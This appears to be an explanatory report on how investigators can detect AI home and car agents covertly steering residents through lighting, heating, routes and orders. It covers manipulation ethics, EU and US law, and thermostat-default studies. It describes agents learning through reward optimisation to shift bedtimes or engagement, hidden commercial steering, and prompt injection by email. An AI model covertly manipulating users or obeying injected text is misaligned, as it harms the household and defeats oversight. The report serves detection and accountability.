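# Detecting covert influence by AI agents that control a user's physical surroundings

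## How home and car agents can steer people without speaking

An AI agent chooses and carries out actions through connected devices or accounts. In a home or car, it may dim a lamp, lower the heating, pick a road or order food. Each of these is a device action. People respond to their surroundings, so a device action can change what someone does next even if the agent never mentions it. Often that is the point of having an agent. The agent's mandate is a written list, for each kind of device action, of what the user has asked for or knowingly permitted. Covert influence occurs when device actions shift a person's behaviour toward an end outside the mandate and nobody tells the person.

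In an imaginary household, an agent runs the heating, the lights, the grocery orders and the car's navigation. At 17:40 on a weekday in November, it sends the driver home by the ring road instead of the usual route through town. At 18:30 it turns up the kitchen lights. At 20:45 it lowers the living room from 21°C to 19°C, and shortly after nine it replaces the cereal in the weekly order with a larger box of another brand. Nobody asked for these changes that evening, though the household had once told the agent to keep the bills down and save them trouble.

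| Device action | Innocent reading | Reading outside the mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring road instead of town | A concert has blocked the centre | The ring road passes a shop that pays for visits |
| Brighter kitchen | It is dark and someone is cooking | People stay up later and buy or watch more |
| Cooler living room | The household wants lower bills | The family goes to bed early, which helps the agent meet an energy target |
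| Different cereal | The usual brand is out of stock and the big box costs less per gram | The new brand pays for its place in the order |

A thermostat set to 19°C looks the same whether the agent is serving the household or steering it. An agent can also do both at once, since the ring road may be quicker and also pass the shop. To tell the two apart, an investigator has to know who the beneficiary is (the party that gains when the person's behaviour shifts) and whether the household agreed to that purpose, neither of which can be seen from inside the home.

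### From a request to a changed room

Most of these agents are built around a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The model produces text, and other software turns some of that text into commands for devices such as a thermostat.

The process starts with a request ("it's cold in here") or a sensor reading, such as motion in the hall at six in the morning. Software passes this to the model with a list of tools, which are functions the model may call. Each tool has a name, a description and the inputs it needs. Many products now supply the list through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol Client*, a help page for a home-automation program, describes MCP as an open standard that lets AI apps use tools and information from other services. The program that runs the model is the client, and the service that offers the tools is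 the server. The client gets the list by sending the server the command "tools/list", according to Google's *MCP Reference*.

The model then writes a tool call that means "set the living-room thermostat to 19". The client sends the call to the server, which passes it to a hub (the box, speaker or online service that communicates with the devices in the home). The thermostat changes its setting and reports the new one back.

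Home Assistant lets an outside app such as Claude or ChatGPT operate the home, and it also lets the home's own agent call outside tools. Amazon's Alexa+ assistant likewise acts as an MCP client to call other companies' services.

Commands to devices are hard to investigate because they don't include the reasons behind them. A hub might receive only a room and a temperature. Whatever led the model to choose them (a remark at breakfast, a standing rule, a line in the operator's instructions) is recorded further up the chain, if at all. The operator is the company that runs the agent and can change its instructions, training or commercial terms. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a three-day workshop of thirty experts in Valencia, describes a supervisor who sees only the final output, although the events that mattered happened earlier,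 in a tool call or a third-party service, and another party may hold the logs. The supervisor lacks provenance, which is the recorded chain from a device action back to the person, rule, message or model decision that caused it.

### What agents can control in late 2026

Google opened its Home MCP service to early access on 16 September 2026. Any agent that supports MCP can now read and control a Google Home, and Google lists Claude and OpenClaw, a popular autonomous agent, among the clients. A connected agent can access every device, from Nest thermostats to light bulbs, and its event history, as Constantin reported in *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents* (2026). It can work out how long the lights stayed on or how many loads of laundry ran in a week. It cannot unlock doors. Google warns in its setup guide that connecting an agent can lead to "unexpected or even undesired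 behaviour".

Two of these powers are directly relevant to detection. The event history gives an agent what it would need to work out how a household reacts to changes. An agent can also generate a dashboard that replaces the Google Home app's own interface, so a resident checking on the agent may be looking at a screen the agent built. The service probably reaches few homes so far. It requires a $20-a-month subscription, is available only in the United States and in English, and requires the user to create a Google Cloud project and configure credentials.

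Amazon controls more of the chain itself. Amazon's *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (July 2026) introduced a toolkit that lets manufacturers open all of a device's features to the assistant. The customer describes a result and Alexa+ picks the setting. In Amazon's example, a parent mentions a child's soccer jersey with a cold-wash label, and the assistant chooses among a washing machine's 30 cycles. Alexa+ can also learn preferences and suggest Routines, Amazon's name for stored automations, such as brewing coffee when the morning alarm goes off. Amazon also announced that customers can pay within the conversation through Amazon Wallet, using the payment method already in their Amazon account.

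Amazon invites partners to build services such as food ordering and ride booking. In October Amazon (2026) added a $99.99 Echo Dot speaker with a built-in hub for lights, locks and thermostats, and a larger speaker whose camera can recognise a cereal box to help the owner reorder it. Amazon runs the assistant, sells the hub, owns the shop and takes the payment. In its published examples the customer asks first or accepts a suggestion, but Amazon already has most of the parts needed for the silent cereal swap in the imaginary household.

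The clearest current example in cars is Google's Gemini assistant, which on 30 April 2026 began to replace the older Google Assistant in vehicles with built-in Google software. According to Agnihotri (2026), in *Your car with Google built-in is about to get smarter*, the assistant turns up the heat and turns on the defroster when a driver remarks that it is foggy and freezing. Google's product page shows it recommending a detour around a concert to save ten minutes. HotHardware's *Google Expands Gemini AI to Cars With Built-In Android* describes a version for General Motors' commercial drivers that can plan three stops and look for the cheapest fuel on the way.

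The driver in Google's example hears the recommendation and can ignore it, but does not hear which roads and restaurants the assistant considered and left out. A commercial preference could shape those omissions without the driver noticing. An odd route is poor evidence of steering by itself, though, because it could also be an error, and Google's help page warns that Gemini can make mistakes.

These assistants are also gaining access to more personal information. Carscoops' *Your Honda's Google Setup Just Got Smarter And A Little More Curious* (2026) explains that Gemini in a Honda can use location, conversation history and connected apps with the owner's consent. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Google brings Gemini Personal Intelligence to Android Auto* that Google's personalisation feature would reach cars with built-in software in the following months. Agnihotri promised drivers access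 to their calendar and Google Home, which would give one assistant access to both the car and the house.

### Three sources of covert influence

Covert influence could come from the operator's commercial interest, from another person who controls or hijacks the agent, or from an aim the agent acquired in training.

The commercial interest is the least speculative, because operators advertise it. Amazon's *Build for Alexa+* promises partners that their services reach customers "at the moment they're ready to act". In an example from Amazon's July announcement, someone mentions a problem with a washer and the assistant suggests finding a repairer on Thumbtack, a marketplace for local services. This is ordinary marketing, and the customer hears it. It would become covert influence if the operator had the agent adjust the home to make such moments more frequent. Nothing in Amazon's material suggests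 that it does this.

Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, expects a similar shift in advertising, from flat adverts to "promotionally altered environments". Rosenberg is writing about headsets that add virtual objects to a real scene, so the argument is not evidence about home agents. The proposed remedy, making virtual products glow or shimmer to mark them as adverts, has no obvious equivalent for a room that is two degrees cooler.

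Another person can misuse an agent that works as its maker intended. A partner may hold the administrator account, or a landlord may have installed the hub. Smart-home abuse cases already show people using connected devices to abuse those they live with. An outsider can attempt the same through prompt injection, planting text in an email, web page or calendar entry so that the model treats it as an instruction. Jenkins and colleagues list prompt injection among the emerging threats to agents. If the same agent reads email and controls the heating, an attacker could use an email to change the thermostat.

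An agent can also acquire an aim in training without anyone choosing it. Developers often shape models by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions, each attempt earns a score, and training makes the higher-scoring actions more likely. The score stands in for what the developer wants. Suppose it is the energy saved, as measured at the meter. Turning down the thermostat saves energy directly, but a living room that grows chilly at 20:45 may also send the family to bed early, so the television and lights go off sooner. The meter reading combines both savings, so training rewards both. Over enough evenings in enough homes, the agent could come to time its cooling for the effect on bedtimes, although the household wanted lower bills and no instruction mentioned bedtime.

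A score based on sales has the same flaw, because it counts an order the customer wanted the same as one that followed a well-timed change in the room. A score based on engagement may be worse. If it counts interactions, an agent that leaves the reading lamp slightly too dim will score higher than one that gets it right, because the user will ask for more light.

An agent can learn to steer people this way only if it is trained on a score that depends on how people react, either in real homes or in a simulation. Operators seldom publish what they reward, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether a given agent meets that condition. Amazon reports that people use their smart-home devices through the assistant nearly 50% more in the month after they switch to Alexa+. This shows that Amazon tracks and publicizes engagement, but not that it trains the assistant to increase it. Jenkins and colleagues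 describe a similar risk in finance, where an agent designed for efficiency may treat rich and poor customers differently because its criteria implicitly favour profit, even if no one intended to discriminate. Both risks are plausible, but the case for them rests on expert reasoning.

The sources can overlap. For example, an operator with a commercial interest may reward its agent for sales and end up with one that uses methods the operator never approved and would be embarrassed to find. Separating the sources is still useful because each leaves different evidence. An operator's interest leaves traces in contracts and system instructions, while another person's control shows up in account permissions and incoming messages. A trained aim may show up only as a pattern in the agent's behavior.

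### Logs, baselines and anomaly detection

Finding such a pattern starts with a log, a dated list of device actions. A bare log shows that the thermostat went to 19°C at 20:45, and a good one also records what caused the change. Logs can have gaps, because an accurate picture of a device depends on the connected service reporting changes promptly, according to Amazon's developer notes, *What's New in Alexa-Enabled Smart Home*. A log that explains every change also records intimate details of the household's life, a tension that Jenkins and colleagues call a paradox of traceability.

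A baseline is a record of normal behaviour that an investigator compares with later behaviour. It might be the living-room temperature at nine each evening during the four weeks before the agent took over. If the agent was already steering people during those weeks, the investigator will mistake the steering for normal behaviour.

Anomaly detection automatically flags events or patterns that depart from a baseline. For instance, software could flag any evening when a room is more than 2°C colder than usual. An open window can trigger the flag as easily as an agent covertly trying to influence the user, so a flag alone doesn't establish motive. The software may also miss drift, a change made in steps too small to stand out individually. If an agent lowers the temperature by 0.1°C a night and the software updates its baseline every week, the room will be 3°C colder after a month, and the software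 won't have flagged any night.

### What evidence there is

As of early December 2026, no home or car agent has been publicly documented covertly steering someone through device actions on its own initiative. This is only weak reassurance, because Google's Home MCP is less than three months old, few households keep the records that would reveal such a case, and the family in the imaginary evening would have had nothing to complain about. The lack of documented cases is also no reason to think the practice is common.

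Investigators currently have to borrow evidence from three related areas. Smart-home abuse cases show what people notice first when someone turns their devices against them. Audits of dark patterns, which are designs that steer users into choices that benefit the provider and that they would not otherwise make, offer ways to test purchases and defaults. Thermostat trials measure how people respond to changed settings by comparing them with a control group or control period (homes or days without the suspected influence). The abuse cases provide fairly direct evidence about influence by people who misuse devices, and the audits do the same for companies with something to sell. There is no such precedent for influence that stems from an aim an agent acquired in training. The thermostat trials can show that a cooler room changes what people do, but not that any agent has learned to exploit this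 effect.

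## Deciding which changes count as covert influence

An agent can make dozens of changes a day, and anyone who is already suspicious when they read the log will find a motive for some of them. An investigator therefore needs a written standard before opening the data. Jenkins and colleagues describe the same problem in organisations, which cannot identify a deviation or say whose fault it was unless they have set explicit limits on what an agent may do.

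Writing the standard requires taking a position on what makes influence manipulative. The main disagreements are whether someone must intend the influence, and whether a hidden change that benefits the person is acceptable.

### Manipulation as hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the most influential account. Persuading people means openly offering them reasons or incentives and leaving the choice to them. Coercing them means removing every acceptable option but one, with their knowledge. Manipulating them means influencing their decisions covertly. The test is whether people are aware of the influence, so an influence can be manipulative even if it improves the decision.

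Susser and colleagues give the example of someone who loves martinis but agrees they shouldn't drink. Friends who parade martinis in front of this person are tempting them, not manipulating them, because the person can see what is going on. Friends who quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol, knowing the person will read them, are manipulating the person, even though this serves the person's own goal. By the same reasoning, an agent that secretly cools a bedroom because its user sleeps badly in the heat is manipulating the user, even if the user sleeps well as a result. Susser and colleagues accept that manipulation is sometimes justified, but count it as a harm to weigh against the benefit.

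Nobody knows everything that influences them, so "hidden" needs a narrower definition. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarettes must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues answer that it need not, because smokers can roughly guess why the warnings are there. If the alcohol lobby had paid for the warnings to turn smokers into drinkers, that reasonable guess would be wrong and the influence would be hidden. Residents likewise assume that a heating agent is trying to keep them comfortable or lower their bills. If another company is paying for cooler evenings, they are mistaken about the purpose, even if they can see the temperature on the wall. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) also defines AI manipulation by its purpose, as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user.

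Two parts of this account are difficult for an investigator to apply. Susser and colleagues require intent, because people expect to be affected by accidents but not by meddling. They also treat manipulation as a "success concept", meaning that it has happened only if it affected the person's decision-making, which may be impossible to establish. They therefore focus on manipulative practices, which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation.

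### When nobody intended the influence

Requiring intent works for a scheming operator or an abusive partner, but not for an agent that learned, without anyone choosing this, to time its cooling for the effect on bedtimes. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) address this kind of case in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, which describes manipulation along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

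An incentive exists if influencing the person raises the score that the system receives in training. The researchers recommend drawing a causal diagram and looking for a path from the system's action to its score that runs through the person. For the heating agent scored on the household's meter, two of the paths are:

- temperature setting → heating used → meter reading → score
- temperature setting → bedtime → television and lights off → meter reading → score

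The path through bedtime gives the agent an incentive to change when people go to bed. Scoring the agent only on the energy used for heating would remove that path, but another might remain because an empty living room needs no heat. An incentive doesn't prove that the agent acts on it, since the agent may never have discovered the effect.

Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This definition doesn't imply that the system is conscious, and it doesn't excuse the designers. Most ways to establish this kind of intent require access to the model's internals, but it may be possible to do without that access by changing how the world responds to the system and seeing whether the system adapts. For example, a family could go to bed at eleven every night for a fortnight, whatever the temperature.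 An agent that had been cooling the house early to influence their bedtime would have reason to stop, while one that was just saving heat would carry on.

Ignoring intent altogether also causes problems. An agent that tries settings at random while learning could hit on a harmful, covert one, and it seems wrong to call that manipulation. Harm is no easier to use as a test, because people disagree about which changes in a person are bad. A tutoring program that orders maths exercises well changes its students on purpose, and they want it to. Covertness is also hard to measure, because people can be wrong about how a system works, and asking whether it influenced them may prompt them to say yes. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) calls covertness a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

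### Nudges and the demand for openness

A nudge predictably shifts people's behaviour by changing the setting in which they choose, without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made the idea famous, and a standard example is a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level. An AI agent that cools the living room so that a family goes to bed earlier does something similar, because the family can still stay up or turn the heating back on.

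Sunstein argues that nudges are inevitable because every choice has some setting, a defence that Koralus (2025) quotes and disputes in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*. Sunstein adds that many nudges are good for people, provided the ends are legitimate and officials are transparent. He even includes "an unexpected chill" among the things that shape choices without anyone being responsible. Koralus thinks this stretches the idea too far, like calling uncharted rainforest a form of garden architecture. The objection is strong in a home, where every room has a temperature but nobody has to choose it for its effect on the people inside.

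If nudges are acceptable only when they are open, how open must they be? Thaler and Sunstein say that a government should not adopt a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend in public. As De Marco and Douglas (2023) point out in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, this doesn't oblige anyone to disclose anything, and critics have demanded that governments actually inform people. Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, takes a position between the two. A general announcement isn't enough, because general permission to use subliminal images, for example, wouldn't limit how they were used. But a sign beside every salad announcing the nudge would weaken its effect. Bovens instead asks that a watchful person be able to detect each individual nudge. *Notes on the limits of nudge ethics* specifies that the person should be able to work out who is behind the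 nudge, what they intend and how it works.

A thermostat display fails this test because it gives only facts about the environment (the room is at 20°C). De Marco and Douglas distinguish these from facts about the effect (cooler rooms may prompt people to go to bed) and about the nudger (someone chose 20°C for that reason). An override button doesn't make up for the missing facts, because people can resist an influence without noticing it. In one of their examples, a health-conscious office worker easily resists a cafeteria arranged to sell him junk food, without ever noticing the arrangement. A resident who turns the heating up every night out of habit could resist an agent's influence in the same way.

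Bovens sees little to object to in nudges people set up for themselves. A user might tell the agent to cool the bedroom at 22:30 to get them to bed, and not to mention it each night. The agent is still being open as long as the user can check what it did on any particular night.

### What the EU AI Act prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* list four conditions that must all hold for the ban to apply. One is that someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it, which any commercial home agent satisfies. The other three concern technique, distortion of behaviour and harm.

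The technique must be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The guidelines' examples include subtle physical sensations that people perceive unconsciously, which are subliminal, and background sounds or images that alter a person's mood, which are manipulative. A slow change in light or temperature could plausibly fit either description. The Commission reads "purposefully" broadly enough to include a system that learned manipulative techniques in training, regardless of what the provider intended, and cites Carroll and colleagues on how this can happen. Merely incidental behaviour is excluded, as long as the provider took appropriate precautions against likely significant harms.

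The technique must also materially distort behaviour, which means appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision and so causing a decision they would not otherwise have made. Nobody needs to have intended this effect. Authorities normally consider the average member of the affected group, but they can consider a specific individual when the manipulation is highly personalised, as it would be with an agent that has learned one household's habits.

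The harm condition will exclude most home cases, because the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The European Commission considers how severe, lasting and reversible the harm is, whether it accumulates, and how vulnerable the people are. Temporary discomfort does not meet the condition, and neither does a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking, though Susser and colleagues would presumably still call that manipulation. Keeping a room slightly cool for an evening is therefore almost certainly lawful under this article. An agent that brightens the lights late at night to keep someone shopping until they are deep in debt comes much closer to the ban.

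An abusive partner who uses the agent may be exempt from the Act's duties on those who use AI systems, because these duties do not apply to purely personal use. However, the Commission does not accept criminal activity as purely personal. The company that supplies the agent keeps its own duties whether or not the use is personal.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 (European Audiovisual Observatory, *Prohibited AI practices*) and remains in force in late 2026. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's global annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's guidelines are non-binding, and authoritative interpretation belongs to the EU's Court of Justice (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

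### Consumer law

Ordinary consumer law is more useful for a silent cereal swap. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices likely to lead an average consumer to make a buying decision they would not otherwise have made. It does not require significant harm, and authorities need not prove that anyone's behaviour changed. Even accurate information can break the rules if a company presents it misleadingly.

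The proposed Digital Fairness Act is meant to update this body of law for online manipulation and addictive design. The Commission's work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. An investigator cannot rely on it yet, because it will bind nobody until the European Parliament and the member states have adopted it.

The main federal rule in the United States is the ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice, and omitting information can be enough. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. Most state and federal law on deceptive practices does not require intent, but Carroll and colleagues note that courts still treat proof of intent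 as key evidence. They also cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who warns that reasonable-person tests work badly when a company targets one individual at one moment of the day, and that the company may be unable to recover what each person experienced.

### Writing the mandate

None of these laws replaces the household's own instructions. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) defines an assistant as acting on the user's behalf "in line with the user's expectations". The imaginary household might record those expectations in a mandate like the one below.

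| Device action | Purpose | Limits | What the agent must tell the household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating | Lower bills | 19–22°C when someone is home; no attempt to change bedtimes | Any change made for another company |
| Lights | Enough light for what people are doing | No changes meant to keep people up | Any new routine |
| Routes | The fastest way home | Up to five minutes longer to save fuel | The reason for a detour, including any payment |
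| Orders | The usual items at a good price | Ask before changing brand | Any paid placement |

The entry on bedtimes matters because "keep the bills down" is ambiguous. The household may have meant only that the agent should run the boiler less, or it may be happy for the agent to influence the family's behaviour as well. The investigator should ask the household which is the case before anyone sees the results.

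When investigating past events, the mandate has to describe what people had permitted at the time, based on dated requests, settings and terms of service. It should leave out what they now wish they had said, and distinguish what they knowingly agreed to from what they merely accepted in small print. Every adult in the home should contribute, since the account holder may have agreed to something on behalf of people who never heard of it. If the mandate doesn't address a change, the investigator writes "not covered" and does not guess.

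### Four questions for each change

The investigator then asks four questions about each change:

1. Was it within the mandate?
2. Could the user easily have learned of it?
3. Whom did it serve?
4. Did anyone's behaviour move?

A change is within the agent's mandate only if both its size and its purpose are allowed. An agent that sets the temperature to 20°C on behalf of an advertiser exceeds its mandate, even though 20°C is within the household's limits.

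The second question adapts Bovens's watchful person. A workable standard is that a resident with ordinary access could find out within a few minutes that the agent made a particular change, and why. A general statement that the agent "optimises comfort" does not meet this standard. Requiring an announcement for every change would make nearly all useful automation covert, while accepting any disclosure would let operators put it where residents are unlikely to find it.

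Asking whom the change served can largely replace the question of intent in the philosophical accounts, and it can be answered without knowing what a company or a model intended. The answer should separate documented evidence, such as a contract that pays the operator a commission, from inference. A party can benefit by chance, so a single convenient change proves little. A repeated pattern that shifts when the person's habits shift is better evidence. Any evidence of intent should also be recorded, because courts and regulators may want it.

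Answering the fourth question requires a control group or control period. If behaviour shifted toward an end outside the mandate and the user could not easily have known, the investigator has found covert influence. If the first three answers point to covert influence but behaviour did not shift, or nobody can tell whether it did, the investigator has found an attempt, which is close to what Susser and colleagues call a manipulative practice and can still justify a complaint. "Unknown" is an acceptable answer to any of the four questions.

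A change that benefits the user can still be covert influence. An agent that secretly cools the bedroom to improve the user's sleep has acted outside its mandate unless someone asked it to. The remedy may be simply to ask the user whether the agent should continue.

### One degree, four causes

Suppose the living room drops from 21°C to 20°C at 20:45, for one of four reasons.

| Cause | Within the mandate? | Easy to learn of? | Whom it served | Finding |
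|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's savings goal | Yes | Yes, the app gives the reason | The household | Not covert influence |
| A utility programme accepted in small print | Accepted, perhaps not knowingly | Yes, if a notice appeared | The utility, and partly the household | Usually a dispute about consent |
| A hidden commercial aim | No | No | The operator or its partner | Covert influence if behaviour moved, otherwise an attempt |
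| A fault | No | Perhaps | Nobody | A repair |

When the agent pursues the savings goal, the family may well go to bed earlier because the room is cooler. Their behaviour has changed, but the temperature change was permitted and open, and the agent was not trying to affect bedtimes.

Utility programmes have led to two public disputes, both about air conditioning in summer and neither involving an AI agent. In June 2021 the Houston television station KHOU reported on a family near the city whose house warmed to 78°F (about 26°C) during a nap. Their thermostat was enrolled in Smart Savers Texas, which entered customers in a sweepstake in exchange for letting a company called EnergyHub adjust their thermostats when electricity demand was high. A phone alert told the family about the three-hour "energy saving event".

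On 30 August 2022, about 22,000 Xcel Energy customers in Colorado could not turn up their air conditioning during a heatwave. Denver7, a local station, reported that they had joined a voluntary programme for a $100 credit and $25 a year. Customers could normally override the programme's thermostat adjustments, but this time the thermostats displayed a message about an energy emergency and stayed locked.

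Whether there was a mandate is uncertain in both cases, because people had signed up without necessarily understanding what they were allowing. Customers received a message, so the changes were not covert, and the programmes were designed to make air conditioners run less whatever people did. The Colorado lockout was more like coercion than manipulation, since it openly took an option away. A winter programme that lowered the heating by a degree without notice would be harder to clear of covert influence. The investigator would need to know whether it was meant to change what residents did, and whether it succeeded.

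As an example of the commercial aim, suppose the operator earns a commission on hot takeaway meals and has found that people order more of them in cool rooms. The agent lowers the temperature on some evenings, and the app describes this as "comfort optimisation". If the household does order more on those evenings, this is covert influence. The AI Act would probably not cover it, because a few extra takeaway orders are not significant harm. The EU's consumer directive and the FTC's deception test are more likely to apply, since the household would want to know about the commission before deciding what to order.

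A fault, such as a software update that resets the evening temperature to 20°C, may lead people to put on jumpers or go to bed, but nobody intended these effects. The investigator should still record when the operator learned of the fault. If the operator finds that the fault is raising takeaway sales and leaves it in place for that reason, it is now using the fault for a hidden commercial aim.

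## How much lighting, temperature and defaults change behaviour

Whether anyone's behaviour changed is the hardest of the four questions to answer from a log, because the answer depends on how small a change the investigator can detect. If a cooler living room made a family go to bed an hour earlier, someone could detect it by writing down their bedtimes. A four-minute effect would be hidden by the ordinary variation that late films and early meetings cause, so an investigator who found no effect would have learned very little.

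Estimates of how much lighting, temperature and defaults change behaviour come from people who altered offices, student rooms and shops, mostly for harmless reasons such as saving energy. None of them used an AI agent. The quality of the evidence varies a good deal, and the largest estimates have the weakest support.

### Light

The closest thing to a test of unnoticed influence by lighting took place in a newly built office at the Open University in Milton Keynes. Rogers, Hazlewood and colleagues (2010), in *Ambient influence*, tested whether lights and displays could draw staff to the stairs instead of the lift. They installed three connected displays in the shared areas. One was a set of twinkling lights in the carpet. Another, called Clouds, used grey balloons to represent people who took the stairs and orange balloons for people who took the lift, according to The Open University's *How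 ambient displays affect behaviour* (2009). Pressure pads counted the traffic, and a screen in the entrance showed the totals. The researchers hoped to influence people as they chose, and also to make them reflect on their own and their colleagues' behaviour.

Staff said they were not aware of having changed their behaviour, but the sensor logs showed a significant shift toward using the stairs. An investigator who had only interviewed the staff would have reported no effect.

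This does not establish that the lights influenced people unconsciously, a question Rogers and colleagues discuss without settling. The pressure pads counted people without identifying them, so nobody could match a person's answer to their footsteps. Some of those who reported no change may have been right, and all of the change may have come from others. The three displays formed one installation, so it is hard to attribute the change to the carpet lights alone, and people in the new building may still have been settling into their routes. The displays were also in plain sight, although staff did not connect the lights with their own behaviour.

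Recordings can mislead too. *Evaluating Ambient Displays in the Wild* describes a light that Messeter and Molenaar put up in a Cape Town bus station for a week in November 2011. Its colour changed as the next bus approached, and they explained it to nobody. Video from the first day suggested that commuters had not noticed the light, but the commuters they interviewed had already worked out what the colours meant. Messeter and Molenaar came to favour comparing several sources of data, as Hazlewood and two other researchers had suggested when looking back on the stairs project.

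Reported effects are larger for lighting that people know about. In *Make Me Move at Work!*, Fortmann, Stratmann and colleagues gave office workers a lamp that turned from green to a brighter red the longer they sat still. Ten people each spent one day with the lamp and one without it. Steps per minute rose by 57%, but that figure leaves out a participant who had gone shopping on her day without the lamp. With her included, the increase is 28%, according to the data behind the paper's chart, and could plausibly be due to chance. Leaving her out was reasonable because a shopping trip isn't part of a normal office day, but an estimate that halves when one person is included gives little idea of the true effect. Fortmann and colleagues acknowledge that a single day cannot separate the lamp's effect from that of its novelty. One participant told them that the lamp had made no difference, although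 his step count had gone up slightly.

Some projects ran for longer but had weaker comparisons. Coutaz, Carlesso and colleagues (2018), in *Will the Last One Out, Please Turn Off the Lights*, kept an energy display running in an office building for 15 months without telling the occupants that it was an experiment. Electricity use fell compared with the year before, but a mild winter or a few empty desks could also have caused the drop. *Ambient Communication*, a trade article in arc magazine, reports another before-and-after comparison, in which moving light on a staircase raised its use by 6% and interactive light added a further 8%. Together, the studies make it plausible that lighting can change where people walk, but they do not give an effect size that an investigator could rely on in a home.

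### Thermostat defaults

The best measurements are of default settings, which apply unless someone changes them. *Testing the effect of defaults on the thermostat settings of OECD employees* (Brown, Johnstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised experiment in an office building of the OECD, an economic organisation of mostly wealthy countries. During the winter heating season, the researchers changed the default on office thermostats and spent six weeks recording the settings employees chose.

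For each 1°C cut in the default, the chosen setting fell by 0.38°C on average. Brown and colleagues attribute 65% of that fall, about 0.25°C, to the occupants' actions. The statistical support for this share is modest (p = 0.044, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05). A 1°C cut lowered the chosen settings more than a 2°C cut did. People who had often adjusted their thermostats before the experiment were less affected, and there was no sign that the effect differed between shared and single offices.

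The master's thesis *Nudgeable, to a Degree* (Nelson-Poteet, 2025) summarises two explanations from Brown and colleagues. People may feel no difference within a certain band of temperatures and adjust the thermostat only when the room leaves that band. A gradual change may also widen the band. If so, the changes most likely to work are also the ones residents are least likely to notice.

Nelson-Poteet ran a larger experiment in the autumn of 2024, in 566 student rooms at the University of Delaware. Each thermostat let residents shift the room's heating and cooling range by up to 3°F (1.7°C) either way. Facilities staff remotely reset the treated rooms to a default at about six in the morning. In some rooms the default was 3°F below the normal range from the start, while in others it began at the normal range and dropped by 1°F a week. Within each of these groups, staff reset some rooms every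 weekday and others only on Tuesdays and Thursdays. They left about a fifth of the rooms alone after an initial reset, as a control group. Nobody told the residents about the study until it was over.

By the fourth week, every treated room had the same low default, and thermostat settings in the four treated groups were 1.0°F to 1.5°F (0.5°C to 0.8°C) lower than expected from the control rooms. That is between a third and a half of the change in the default, close to the OECD result even though the building, occupants and thermostats were different. Air temperature fell less than the settings did. In rooms that went straight to the low default, the air was a little over 0.5°F (0.3°C) cooler on average across the four weeks.

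Residents of the control rooms also chose cooler settings over time, on their own, and the average fell by about 0.85°F between the week before the experiment and the fourth week. In one treated group, settings fell by 1.9°F over the same period, but only about 1.0°F of this was due to the default. A household that compares an agent's first month with the month before could miss a similar drift and blame the agent for nearly twice the effect it had.

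In 188 of the 566 rooms, nobody touched the thermostat during the four weeks. Of the 235 residents who completed a survey afterwards, about a quarter had not known how to adjust their thermostat and 27% thought it was broken, although an audit of the rooms found no broken thermostats. A log without overrides therefore doesn't show that residents are content.

An agent could make its settings easier to override, because asking aloud for more heat takes less effort than crossing a room. More than four in five Delaware respondents said they would adjust the temperature more often if it were easier. An agent could also restore its own setting as often as its operator wanted, although in Delaware, resetting rooms every weekday changed the average only slightly more than resetting them twice a week.

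### Slow changes, suspicion and what lasts

Software has trouble flagging drift, so it matters whether slow changes also influence people more, and the evidence is split. *Raising the AC temperature in the tropics, one degree at a time* (Somasundaram, Koch and Lim, 2023) found that gradual changes to air conditioning on a university campus lasted better than abrupt ones, which agrees with the OECD result. Gradual changes had no such advantage in Delaware, but that comparison was not entirely fair. Left to themselves, the students there preferred rooms about 1.7°F below the normal range, so for the first two weeks the gradual schedule was pulling them toward warmer rooms than they wanted. An investigator should look for both slow and sudden changes.

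Residents were poor judges of whether someone had altered their rooms. After explaining the study, Nelson-Poteet asked them whether they thought their own room had been part of it. Half of the respondents from treated rooms said yes (84 of 167), as did 35% of those from control rooms (22 of 62). If there had been equal numbers of treated and control rooms, about 59% of the yes answers would have been correct, compared with 50% by guessing. Ten people from control rooms reported that the study had affected them negatively.

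In a pilot the previous spring, however, staff tried the same kind of resets in warm weather and abandoned them after a week because so many students complained. Complaints can therefore reveal an agent that causes strong discomfort, but an agent that keeps conditions comfortable may prompt none.

People also resist defaults when they are paying attention. *Nudges for People Who Think*, a 2026 conference paper by Ostrovksy, Szollosi and Szanto, reports an experiment in which participants chose a setting for a hypothetical thermostat. The default ranged from 14°C to 32°C, but their choices did not vary systematically with it. They mainly cited comfort and cost as their reasons, and many suspected a trick, especially when the default was extreme. In a second experiment, giving a reason for the default barely changed the outcome.

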